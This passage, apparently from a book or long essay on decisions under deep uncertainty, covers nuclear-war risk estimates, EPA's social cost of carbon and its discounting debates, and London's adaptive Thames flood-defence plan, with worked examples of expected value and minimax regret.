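His proposal for a serious study ultimately led Congress to require the report on risk analysis methods that the National Academies published in 2023, according to a member of the report's committee writing in a volume from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The committee concluded that there is little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and that analysts often have only expert judgement for some parts of the problem. Its conclusions do not include a yearly figure. The committee recommended making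 assumptions and uncertainties clear, and suggested that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to a decision-maker than estimating the absolute risk.

The committee also wanted better knowledge of the effects of nuclear war, including fires in modern cities, changes to the climate, and social and political consequences. Without that knowledge, no one could calculate the expected harm, even with an accurate probability of war. The committee could not say whether the overall risk was rising or falling, but it found that the uncertainty had grown in recent decades with new technology and competition among more nuclear powers.

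Governments have acted without such estimates. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, some 45 years before Hellman looked for a study of how often deterrence might fail. In the 1950s, by contrast, the US military was already writing reports on acceptable risks of an accidental nuclear detonation. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, Hellman applied a criterion from one of those reports to full-scale war and got a limit of about 0.0005% a year. He thought the actual risk was at least 100 times higher. Nobody can repeatedly test how leaders behave in a crisis the way engineers can test a warhead's safety devices.

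The 2024 survey shows how even a disputed probability could help with a spending decision. Williams and colleagues asked about a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median specialist thought that giving a nonprofit group $500 million to promote it would raise the chance of its creation from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, the expected number of lives saved is

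0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 12,500,

at a cost of $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give about 1,200 lives, at roughly $420,000 each. Both costs are far below the $10.4 million per predicted death implied by the NRC's example threshold for radiation protection, so an official could favour the spending without deciding which group is right about the risk of war. The official would still have to believe that the money could change what nuclear-armed governments do. If it could not, the $500 million would save nobody, whatever the risk of war.

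## The social cost of carbon: pricing climate damage to the year 2300

Regulators who limit carbon emissions have to weigh costs that companies will pay within a few years against damage that will continue for centuries. Economists price that damage using the social cost of carbon, which is the total harm, in money, that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does to people worldwide. At $190 a tonne, a rule that prevents a million tonnes of emissions brings $190 million in benefits, which a regulator can compare with the cost of the rule.

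EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimates that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes $190 of damage, in 2020 dollars. The estimate includes damage up to 2300 and uses a discount rate that starts at about 2% a year. Starting at 2.5% lowers the estimate to $120, and starting at 1.5% raises it to $340.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

EPA's economists first needed to know how many people the damage would affect and how rich they would be. They took a large set of possible paths for population, income and emissions up to 2300 from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. The institute's researchers had based these paths partly on expert elicitation, since no data exist for later centuries.

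For each path, a climate model calculated temperatures, first without and then with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide. The difference between the two runs is the warming the pulse causes. In *Loading the DICE Against Life*, Keen attacks economists for making up crude climate models instead of using climate scientists' models. EPA largely avoided this problem by choosing a simplified model that climate scientists had calibrated to their larger ones.

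Damage functions then estimate the lost income, deaths and other harm from warming and put a price on each. EPA used one from the research group Climate Impact Lab, one from Resources for the Future, and one based on a statistical summary of earlier studies. The economists discounted each year's damage back to the year of the emission and added up the results. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs and took the mean. A few runs with very high damage raise this mean, as with the mean dose at Yucca Mountain.

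At the 2% discount rate, the three damage functions give $190, $190 and $200 for a tonne emitted in 2020, so the choice between them affects the estimate far less than the choice of discount rate. But for a tonne emitted in 2030, two of the functions give similar totals with different breakdowns.

| Type of damage | Climate Impact Lab | Resources for the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $179 | $104 |
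| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
| Labour productivity | $47 | not included |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Published total | $233 | $219 |

The two estimates of damage to agriculture differ by a factor of about 25. The higher figures in each row add up to $342, and the lower ones, counting the missing entry as zero, add up to $106. The close agreement between the totals is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

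The year 2300 is a practical end date because discounting greatly reduces the weight of later damage. At a constant 2% discount rate, a dollar of damage in 2300 adds less than half a cent to the total. EPA cites a finding that the discounted damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2022 peaks around 2070. Without discounting, stopping at 2300 would omit a lot of harm, because some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years.

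The estimate also omits most damage from storms, floods and changes in rainfall, as well as most tipping points, where a little more warming sets off a large and often irreversible change. Omitted damage counts as zero, so EPA considers its figures likely underestimates. One study it cites found that including eight tipping points would raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives a newer estimate of the cost of work lost to heat. Adding that $41 to EPA's figure would count some of this cost twice, because one of the three damage functions already includes lost work.

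### The Ramsey rule

Most economists derive the discount rate from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928. Suppose someone gives up a dollar today so that people in t years can have more. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how much richer those people will be. If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, it will by then be e^(gt) times today's level.

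An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists commonly assume that its value to someone who consumes an amount c is proportional to c^(−η). If η (eta) is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from the dollar, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. If consumption grows at a rate g, a dollar in t years is therefore worth e^(−ηgt) times as much as a dollar today. Some economists also give welfare less weight merely for being later, at a rate ρ (rho), which multiplies the value by e^(−ρt).

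If a dollar invested today earns a yearly return r, it grows to e^(rt) dollars. The sacrifice breaks even when

e^(rt) × e^(−ηgt) × e^(−ρt) = 1, so r = ρ + ηg.

This r is the discount rate. Even someone who cares equally about every generation (ρ = 0) will discount future damage if future people will be richer. If they will be poorer, g is negative and the discount rate can be negative too, so a dollar of damage counts for more in the future than it does now. This happens in some years of EPA's simulations.

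### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government and concluded that the world should cut emissions quickly and deeply. William Nordhaus of Yale University, who built DICE, one of the first models to combine the economy and the climate, preferred a modest carbon price that would rise over time. Stern put the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $85, and Nordhaus put it at about $8. Much of the difference came from their choice of discount rate.

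| | ρ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $62 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $22 million |

Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to give their welfare less weight. Ramsey had also called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible". Stern discounted future welfare at 0.1% a year instead of zero only because humanity might not survive to suffer the damage. That rate implies roughly a 90% chance of surviving a century. It was an assumption, since nobody has data on the frequency of human extinction.

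One objection is that such a low ρ, combined with an η of 1, implies that people today should save an implausibly large share of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway. The economist Partha Dasgupta thought Stern should have used a higher η to reflect more concern for inequality. In a growing economy, a higher η would raise the discount rate, because the people making the sacrifice are poorer than those who benefit.

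Nordhaus based his discount rate on the returns people actually earn on investments. At 5.5% a year, $22 million grows to $1 trillion in 200 years. If a government spends $1 billion to prevent $1 trillion of damage 200 years from now, it leaves future generations worse off than if it had invested the money for them. But this holds only if someone invests the money, keeps it invested for 200 years and pays it to the people who suffer the damage. No government has set up such a fund. Severe climate damage could also reduce the growth on which the returns depend.

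The ethical dispute over ρ accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates. The rest comes from different assumptions about growth and about the value of an extra dollar to richer people. If Nordhaus had used Stern's 0.1% for ρ, his rate would still have been 4.1%, and $1 trillion in 200 years would be worth about $320 million today.

The market argument can also support a low discount rate. EPA started from market data too, but it used government bonds, which are safer than shares and pay less. After inflation, ten-year US Treasury bonds returned between 1.55% and 1.98% a year from 1991 to 2020, depending on the measure of expected inflation. Over the longer period from 1973, the range was 2.12% to 2.80%. EPA relied mainly on the later period because research suggested the fall in interest rates would last. The choice of period has a large effect because changing the discount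 rate by half a percentage point changes the social cost of carbon by $70 or more.

Housing leases in Britain and Singapore provide rare market evidence of how people value money a century or more ahead, because some run for about a hundred years and others last indefinitely. Economists compared their prices and estimated a discount rate of 2.6% for payments 100 years away, which they regarded as an upper limit on the rate for safe investments. Surveys of economists have found a median recommended rate of 2%. These rates are closer to Stern's than to Nordhaus's, although EPA did not adopt Stern's ethical argument.

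### Discount rates that fall over time

When future interest rates are uncertain, an analyst should discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future. Suppose the rate will stay at either 1.4% or 5.5% for 200 years, with equal probability. The expected value today of $1 trillion of damage 200 years from now is the average of $62 billion and $22 million, or about $31 billion. A constant rate of about 1.75% gives the same answer. Discounting at the average of the two rates, 3.45%, gives only about $1.1 billion.

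The equivalent rate is higher for shorter periods, at about 2.6% for damage 50 years away and 3.4% for damage next year. In the long run, the high-rate case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the low rate determines the result. The argument depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If rates varied randomly from year to year, they would average out over two centuries and the equivalent rate would hardly fall.

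Since 2003 the British Treasury has used a schedule of discount rates that starts at 3.5% and falls to 1% for effects more than 300 years away. EPA instead applied the Ramsey rule separately to each simulated path, so the discount rate rises with consumption growth, and damage counts most in the futures where people are poorest. With EPA's central values for ρ and η, 0.2% and 1.24, the rate is about 3.9% when consumption grows by 3% a year and 0.2% when it does not grow.

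None of this settles the argument between Stern and Nordhaus, because they disagree about how much weight someone born in 2150 deserves. That is a moral question, unlike the level of interest rates in 2150, which people will eventually learn. Averaging the two men's discount rates treats their disagreement as a measurement error.

### Weitzman's theorem

In a 2009 article, Martin Weitzman of Harvard University argued that the worst possible outcomes could matter more than the discount rate. From 22 published studies, he estimated a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by more than 7°C, and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since given a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C for this warming, which implies that such extremes are less likely but doesn't rule them out.

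Weitzman's theorem is about how much people today should pay to guarantee one extra unit of future consumption. That amount depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its severity increases. If η is 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. The table compares two sets of made-up probabilities. Each contribution is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome.

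| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Probability (thin tail) | Contribution | Probability (fat tail) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.5% | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.01% | 0.0064 | 0.25% | 0.16 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 0.001% | 0.0026 | 0.125% | 0.32 |

With the thin tail, the contributions shrink as the disasters get worse, and even an endless list of them adds up to only about 0.07. With the fat tail, the contributions grow, so the total has no limit. Both sets give the same probability that consumption will halve and differ only on disasters that nobody has observed, so experience can't show which is right.

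Weitzman showed that a fat tail arises when scientists have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, averaging over all its possible widths produces a tail that shrinks so slowly that the expected value is infinite, whatever the discount rate. This result requires that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as it does.

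Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special conditions: a very fat tail, extreme aversion to risk, and a society that cannot learn and respond in time. Under the same assumptions about preferences, even a tiny chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity would justify unlimited spending, and nobody acts that way. He also expected governments to cut emissions faster if the early signs were bad. In his model, a catastrophe required severe warming, steeply rising damage and a failure of policy together.

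The reply is a good reason to reject an infinite price, and Weitzman himself did not think people should pay one. He avoided infinity by limiting how much society would pay to survive. The result then depends on where the analyst sets that limit, and the same difficulty arises when philosophers put a value on all future lives. Carbon dioxide that people have already emitted keeps warming the planet after they discover the danger, which weakens Nordhaus's point about learning. However, the theorem assumes that a dollar saved today is certain to reach people in the disaster, which no climate policy can guarantee.

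EPA's formula makes unlikely, extreme damages hard to value because raising η gives more weight to disasters that leave people poor but also raises the discount rate when the economy grows. EPA chose η to match interest rates and acknowledged that the result probably understates how much people would pay to avoid risk.

### What the damage functions rest on

In DICE, Nordhaus assumed that the share of world income lost to climate change rises with the square of the warming. In the 2016 version,

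share of income lost = 0.00236 × (warming in °C)².

That is about 2% at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. Weitzman proposed a curve that gives a loss of about 3% at 3°C but 50% at 6°C. The two curves are close at the temperatures for which researchers have some evidence, but nobody has observed an economy in a world 6°C warmer.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2013 that the damage functions in such models were "completely ad hoc, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". He thought the models gave a false impression of precision and were no help in assessing the possibility of a catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the problem. He still supported a carbon tax, and thought policy should be based on openly stated judgements about how likely and how bad a catastrophe might be.

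Defenders of the models replied that a government cannot avoid using some value for carbon, because ignoring the damage amounts to valuing it at zero. That is a good reason to produce a figure, but it doesn't make any particular damage function reliable. Later research by the Climate Impact Lab and others gave a better answer by estimating damage from records of how heat has affected deaths, harvests and work. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called the 2023 estimate "a huge advance". She had co-chaired the National Academies committee whose recommendations EPA was following. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) described EPA's work as the best available science, though the institute had supplied much of it.

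The new research addresses part of Pindyck's criticism. Estimates of health damage, the largest category in the table for 2030, now have evidence behind them. But researchers still have to extrapolate from today's weather to a hotter and richer world, and EPA's figure still includes little of the potential damage from the catastrophe that worried Pindyck most.

### The retracted Nature paper

A damage estimate based on data can also be badly wrong. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. They compared past temperature and rainfall with economic growth in regions within countries, then projected the relationship forward. They estimated that within 26 years climate change would make world income 19% lower than it would otherwise be, and that it would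 cost $38 trillion a year by 2049.

According to Retraction Watch (2025), the paper projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies, and its data for Uzbekistan contained anomalies. When critics removed Uzbekistan, the estimate came close to the earlier ones. Christof Schötz, who also works at the Potsdam institute, argued separately that the paper understated its uncertainty. The economies of regions in the same economic zone tend to rise and fall together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent regions would. In his view, the results were not statistically significant after correcting for this.

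The authors corrected the data, changed their method and lowered their estimate from 19% to 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty. Nature judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that they would submit a new version for review and that they still found the damage by mid-century would exceed the cost of cutting emissions. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection.

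By then, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had already based its latest estimates of climate damage on the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. EPA's $190 does not depend on the paper, because EPA finished its report five months before the paper appeared. Removing the faulty data brought the paper's estimate back in line with earlier studies that also found substantial losses, so the retraction does not suggest that the damage is close to zero.

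### How American rules used the figure

Federal agencies began using the social cost of carbon regularly in 2008, after a federal appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule because the government had ignored the value of cutting emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero". In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group so that all agencies would use the same figures.

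Even a wide range of estimates can settle many decisions. If a rule costs $30 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it prevents, its benefits exceed its costs whether a tonne does $120, $190 or $340 of damage, so nobody has to choose between the discount rates behind those estimates. A rule that costs $250 a tonne passes only at $340, the estimate that uses the lowest discount rate, and its supporters would have to defend that rate.

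The figure has changed a great deal between administrations. During President Trump's first term, agencies used values between about $1 and $7 a tonne, mainly because they counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates as high as 7%. If every country ignored the harm its emissions do elsewhere, all of them would cut emissions less than would benefit them jointly. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage and set an interim value of $51. EPA proposed raising it to $190 in late 2022, as E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon* reported. The agency used the new estimates in its December 2023 rule on oil and gas wells.

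National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) objected that EPA had roughly tripled the damage per tonne while projecting less than a third of the total emissions. If each tonne does more harm in a hotter world, lower emissions should reduce the damage per tonne, but other changes more than offset this. The Resources for the Future model gave $80 per tonne at a 3% discount rate, the rate used for the $51 estimate, and $185 at 2%. Most of the increase therefore came from the lower discount rate, and the rest from new evidence and methods.

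### Dropping the figure in 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May, Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies not to put a monetary value on harm from greenhouse gases unless the law plainly required it. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, expected such cases to be "few to none". He argued that too much was uncertain, including future population, economic growth, technology, the discount rate and whether emissions were changing the climate at all.

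That list is fair except for the last item, on which the scientific evidence is strong. EPA had represented population, growth and interest rates as ranges because they are uncertain. But uncertainty about the size of the damage doesn't justify leaving it out while counting the costs of regulation in dollars. The University of Chicago economist Michael Greenstone told the New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy, as Friedman reported.

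In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. Officials advertised savings of $1.3 trillion. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, found that EPA's main analysis also projected almost $1.5 trillion in costs through 2055, chiefly for fuel, repairs and insurance. Projected costs therefore exceeded savings even with climate damage left out, although savings were larger under some alternative assumptions, such as cheaper oil. EPA defended the repeal on legal grounds.

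In September, EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on power plant emissions, effective 16 November. This time it relied largely on technical and economic arguments, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), so the value of climate damage matters more. EPA (2026) put the savings at up to $310 billion. That equals the damage from about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne, slightly more than American power plants emit in a year, or from about 6 billion tonnes at $51 a tonne. A group of mostly Democratic states and municipalities challenged the repeal in court on 1 October (Setty, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*, 2026).

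States can still use the figure in their own planning. WVTF's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026) reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia uses $262 a tonne in her energy plan. That is roughly EPA's estimate at a 2% discount rate for a tonne emitted in 2025, adjusted for inflation. Steve Haner of the Jefferson Forum dismissed it as a made-up number for selling wind and solar power. Tim Cywinski of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said planners would be "flying blind" if they ignored the damage altogether, though he was happy to debate the size of the number.

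## The Thames flood defences: planning without agreed probabilities

EPA averaged 10,000 simulated futures to set its price for a tonne of carbon dioxide, so it needed a probability distribution for every uncertain input. London's flood planners had to look similarly far ahead without agreed distributions. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, keeps storm tides out of the city, and its designers expected it to last until 2030. In the early 2000s the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had to work out how to protect London until 2100. Scientists could not say how fast the sea would rise, partly because their models left out some of the ways ice sheets break up.

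The Environment Agency's project began in 2002, took six years and cost about £16 million. The final version of its plan, the *TE2100 Plan* (2012), covers the tidal Thames from west London to the sea. Flood planners around the world now study it as a model, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling flood risk* (2023).

### From sea levels to a sequence of defences

The Thames team first asked how much water the existing walls and barrier could hold back, what could replace them, and at what sea level it would become very hard to protect London in its present form. They then used projections to estimate when the water might reach each limit. Climate planners often start with a forecast instead, then calculate the damage and choose a defence.

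The planners mainly assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100. In the extreme scenario, called H++, the highest storm tides rose by 2.7 metres. Scientists based this scenario partly on evidence of how fast the sea rose in the last warm period between ice ages, about 125,000 years ago, and gave it no probability. An earlier version had reached 4.2 metres, but they lowered it after research suggested that climate change would strengthen North Sea storm surges less than they had feared.

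Later projections of sea-level rise by 2100 are well below the extreme. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a rise of up to 1.15 metres in the estuary under a high scenario. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain.

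The engineers arranged the possible measures into sequences, an approach now called adaptive pathways. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) shows a decision point before each set of works in a sequence. According to the London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), every sequence starts with maintaining the present system and raising the walls downstream of the barrier. The sequences then branch, and the agency could improve the existing barrier, let four areas of marsh flood during storms so that the barrier lasts longer, build a new barrier nearer the sea, or build one with locks for ships.

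The partnership also lists the limits at which each step is needed. Two of them use the 1-in-1,000 water level, the height, measured from Britain's standard reference height, that a flood has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year. The deadlines in the table come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, last updated in December 2025.

| Existing defence | Limit | Next step | Deadline |
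|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream walls | 1-in-1,000 level at Southend passes 5.24 m | Raise by 0.3 or 0.6 m | 2040 |
| Upstream walls | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise by 0.5 m | 2050 |
| Thames Barrier | 1-in-1,000 level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | Improve or replace it; raise downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 m | 2070 |
| Upstream walls, already raised once | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise by another 0.5 m | 2090 |
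| Barrier with one set of gates | Too many closures for ordinary high tides | Second set of gates, and locks | 2120 |

The limit of 50 closures leaves engineers enough time to maintain the gates. The agency closes the barrier when it forecasts that the river will overtop the walls upstream, and as the sea rises, more ordinary high tides will reach that height. If the upstream walls are higher, the agency can let more of those tides through and keep the barrier for storms.

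If sea-level projections change, the agency may move the deadlines, but the heights of the new walls will stay the same. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can therefore agree on what to build and argue only about when. They will gradually disagree less about the timing as more measurements come in.

### Lead times and trigger points

Large flood defences take decades to plan and build, so work on a new one has to start well before the old one reaches its limit. The moment when work has to start is called the trigger point. After the North Sea flood of 1953, officials did not choose a site for the Thames Barrier until the late 1960s. Construction began in 1974, and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984.

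Suppose a defence fails once the sea has risen by half a metre from today, and its replacement takes 30 years.

| Yearly rise | Time until the defence fails | When work must start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 100 years | in 70 years |
| 10 mm | 50 years | in 20 years |
| 20 mm | 25 years | 5 years ago |

Planners who expect the sea to rise 10 millimetres a year might decide to start work once it has risen by 20 centimetres. If the true rate is 5 millimetres, they will start 30 years earlier than necessary. If it is 20 millimetres, they will reach the trigger after 10 years and finish 15 years too late. A trigger based only on sea level fails when the sea rises much faster than expected, so planners also have to watch the rate.

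The Thames team chose ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people and buildings on the floodplain. The Environment Agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its publication *Taking an adaptive approach*.

Keeping several options open also costs money. A new barrier would need land on both banks, probably at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, where demand for land is very high. Until the Environment Agency chooses an option, it needs rights to land for all of them.

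### What the 2023 update brought forward

The Environment Agency's *The Thames Estuary 2100 Environmental Report Summary* (2009) had two front-runners for the end of the century, improving the existing defences or building a barrier at Long Reach. It called a final choice premature for works 60 years away. In its first full update, the agency found that the costs and benefits of the options had moved much closer together, so it kept all of them open. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the new dates:

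- The agency must choose the barrier option by 2040 instead of 2050. The option must still be working by 2070.
- Owners of the upstream walls must raise them by 2050 instead of 2065.
- The downstream walls are still due by 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan them instead of 5.

The agency made these changes even though, according to the London Climate Change Partnership, sea level was close to the expected path. It moved the barrier decision to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction, and it moved the upstream date because the barrier was closing more often. Brand and Haigh describe a computer tool that projects future closures by simulating many combinations of sea level, tides, storm surges and river flow. The planners adjusted their deadlines in response to its results.

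The update is good evidence that regular reviews can correct a long-term plan. It also shows that misjudging construction time can matter as much as misjudging sea level.

### Robust decisions and regret

The RAND study that defined deep uncertainty set out a method, called robust decision making, for finding policies that work across many futures. Analysts test a proposed policy in thousands of simulated futures, each with different assumptions. They look for the futures in which it fails and work out what those futures have in common, such as fast sea-level rise combined with slow construction. Then they change the policy to deal with that weakness and test it again. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

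The Thames planners shared this procedure's aim of finding a robust decision, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures rather than best in a single one. They did not follow the procedure exactly, and they also used ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Minimax regret is a simpler rule with a similar purpose. An option's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best option in that future. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Practical Techniques for Valuing Adaptive Capacity in FCERM Options Appraisal*, a paper on choosing flood defences, includes a regret table in millions of pounds. The costs below are made up.

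| Option | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if it rises fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, with a trigger | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 50 |

If the sea rises slowly, doing nothing is best, so building now has a regret of 10 and waiting has a regret of 4. If it rises fast, building now is best, and waiting has a regret of 3. Waiting has the smallest maximum regret, even though it is not the cheapest option in either future. Choosing the smallest maximum regret is also less cautious than preparing for the worst case, which would mean building now, because building now costs at most 10 and waiting could cost 13.

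Expected cost leads to the same choice over a wide range of probabilities. Let p be the chance of a fast rise. Building now costs 10, waiting costs 4 + 9p on average, and doing nothing costs 60p. Waiting is cheaper than doing nothing when

4 + 9p < 60p, so p > 4/51, or about 8%,

and cheaper than building now when

4 + 9p < 10, so p < 6/9, or about 67%.

Someone who puts the chance of a fast rise at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% can both support waiting. But at 5%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 3, compared with 4.45 for waiting, so a person who seriously doubts the danger has a consistent reason to reject the plan. People who disagree about how likely a fast rise is can use this method to agree on a plan, but only if they all take the possibility seriously.

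### When waiting is safe

Waiting does well in the example because the trigger always works. Suppose instead that the trigger has a one in four chance of failing if the sea rises fast, and that failure costs as much as doing nothing. The average cost of waiting under a fast rise then goes up from 13 to about 25, and waiting is best only if the chance of a fast rise is between about 10% and 29%. If the trigger fails 57% of the time or more, waiting is never the best choice, however likely a fast rise is.

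An adaptive plan therefore works only if people have warning of the danger, can act in time, and can recover from mistakes. These conditions also matter for AI companies' policies of adding safeguards when tests reveal new capabilities.

Tide gauges record sea level continuously, so planners have warning of a rise. The count of barrier closures is harder to interpret, because the barrier also closes to control river flooding. By 18 February in the wet winter of 2013–14, the agency had closed the gates 43 times, 38 of them because of river flooding, according to Carbon Brief (2014). The total for the season reached 50. A trigger based on that year alone would have gone off mainly because of rain. Averaging over several years prevents that false alarm but delays the response if closures really are increasing.

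London may no longer be able to act in time. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because heavier use was straining it. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. If it takes that long, work would have to begin by 2030 to finish by 2060, and would have had to begin in 2020 to finish by 2050. The agency's published deadline for choosing an option is still 2040. Caroline Douglass, its director for flood risk, said the agency was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

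The upstream walls may also be raised too late. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, cites the Financial Times's figure of 50 barrier closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising those walls. Some people at the agency doubt that the work is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. The agency already plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods, which could reduce closures but will increase the flood risk in parts of west London.

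No one has committed the money either. The officials put the cost of a replacement at £20 billion or more, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. In a letter published as UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, the project's advisory group asked the environment secretary for long-term funding and a legal basis for the plan in local planning. The Environment Agency promised an investment strategy by 2025 proposing how to pay for a new barrier, but in August 2026 it was still exploring its options. A government can use an adaptive plan as an excuse to put off expensive decisions, since it can always say it is waiting for better information.

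London could recover from raising a flood wall ten years too early, because the agency would lose only the use of the money for those years. If the agency raises one too late, a storm could flood part of an area that is home to 1.42 million people. The city could rebuild, as eastern England did after 1953, but any deaths would be irreversible.

### Probabilities hidden in the scenarios

Critics of these methods object that planners who refuse to state probabilities still use them when they choose which scenarios to include. That choice can change the decision. Suppose the planners in the made-up example add a third future with an extreme sea level rise, in which building now still costs 10, waiting costs 30 and doing nothing costs 200. The largest regret from waiting becomes 20, while the largest from building now stays at 10, so building now becomes the choice under the minimax regret rule.

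Minimax regret makes this switch whether the extreme future has a 20% chance or a one in a million chance. Expected cost depends on the probabilities, and if the chances are 69% for a slow rise, 30% for a fast one and 1% for an extreme one, waiting costs about 7 on average while building now costs 10. Under minimax regret, whoever draws up the list of futures can therefore decide the result, and leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it no chance.

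Adding an option can also change the result, even if the rule does not select that option. Suppose planners facing the original two futures also consider a scheme that costs 30 if the sea rises slowly and 2 if it rises fast. The lowest cost in the fast future is now 2, so the largest regret from waiting becomes 11. The largest regret is 30 for the scheme and still 10 for building now, so the rule selects building now, although the costs of building and waiting have not changed.

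The Thames planners had to make such judgements. When they lowered the extreme scenario from 4.2 to 2.7 metres, they treated anything higher as too unlikely to plan for by 2100. Their end date also excludes later rises, such as the "reasonable worst-case scenario" in the study reported by Xinhua, in which the sea around Britain rises by more than 15 metres by 2300, far more than the plan's walls could hold back. The Environment Agency also considers barriers with locks too expensive to justify by 2070 "given current sea level rise projections", which is a judgement about how likely a faster rise is.

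The objection is correct, but the methods are still useful. It is easier to decide that a rise of 2.7 metres deserves attention and one of 5 metres does not than to give a probability to every height in between. Planners can also test their choice of scenarios by adding a worse one and checking whether the first step changes. On the Thames, every sequence began with maintaining the defences and raising the downstream walls, so the planners could start without deciding how bad the worst case was. The choice of barrier in 2040 will depend much more on which scenarios they include.

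The agency uses ordinary probabilities where it has data. A 1-in-1,000 water level is based on an estimate of how often storms push the river to a given height at a given sea level, and tide records provide some evidence for that estimate. The deep uncertainty is about how the sea level will change over the century.

Even if the agency knew exactly how the sea would change, it would still have to decide whom to protect. The plan divides the estuary into 23 areas. In most of them, the agency intends to reduce the flood risk or keep it from growing. In the marshes of the outer estuary, it will mostly keep the defences at their present height and accept more frequent floods, because few properties there would benefit from higher walls.

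## Expected-value calculations over the whole human future

The Thames plan extends to 2100 and EPA's carbon price to 2300. Some philosophers instead try to count everyone who might ever live. Nearly all of those people would live in the distant future, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of human extinction can seem more valuable than any other use of the same money. Supporters call this view strong longtermism.

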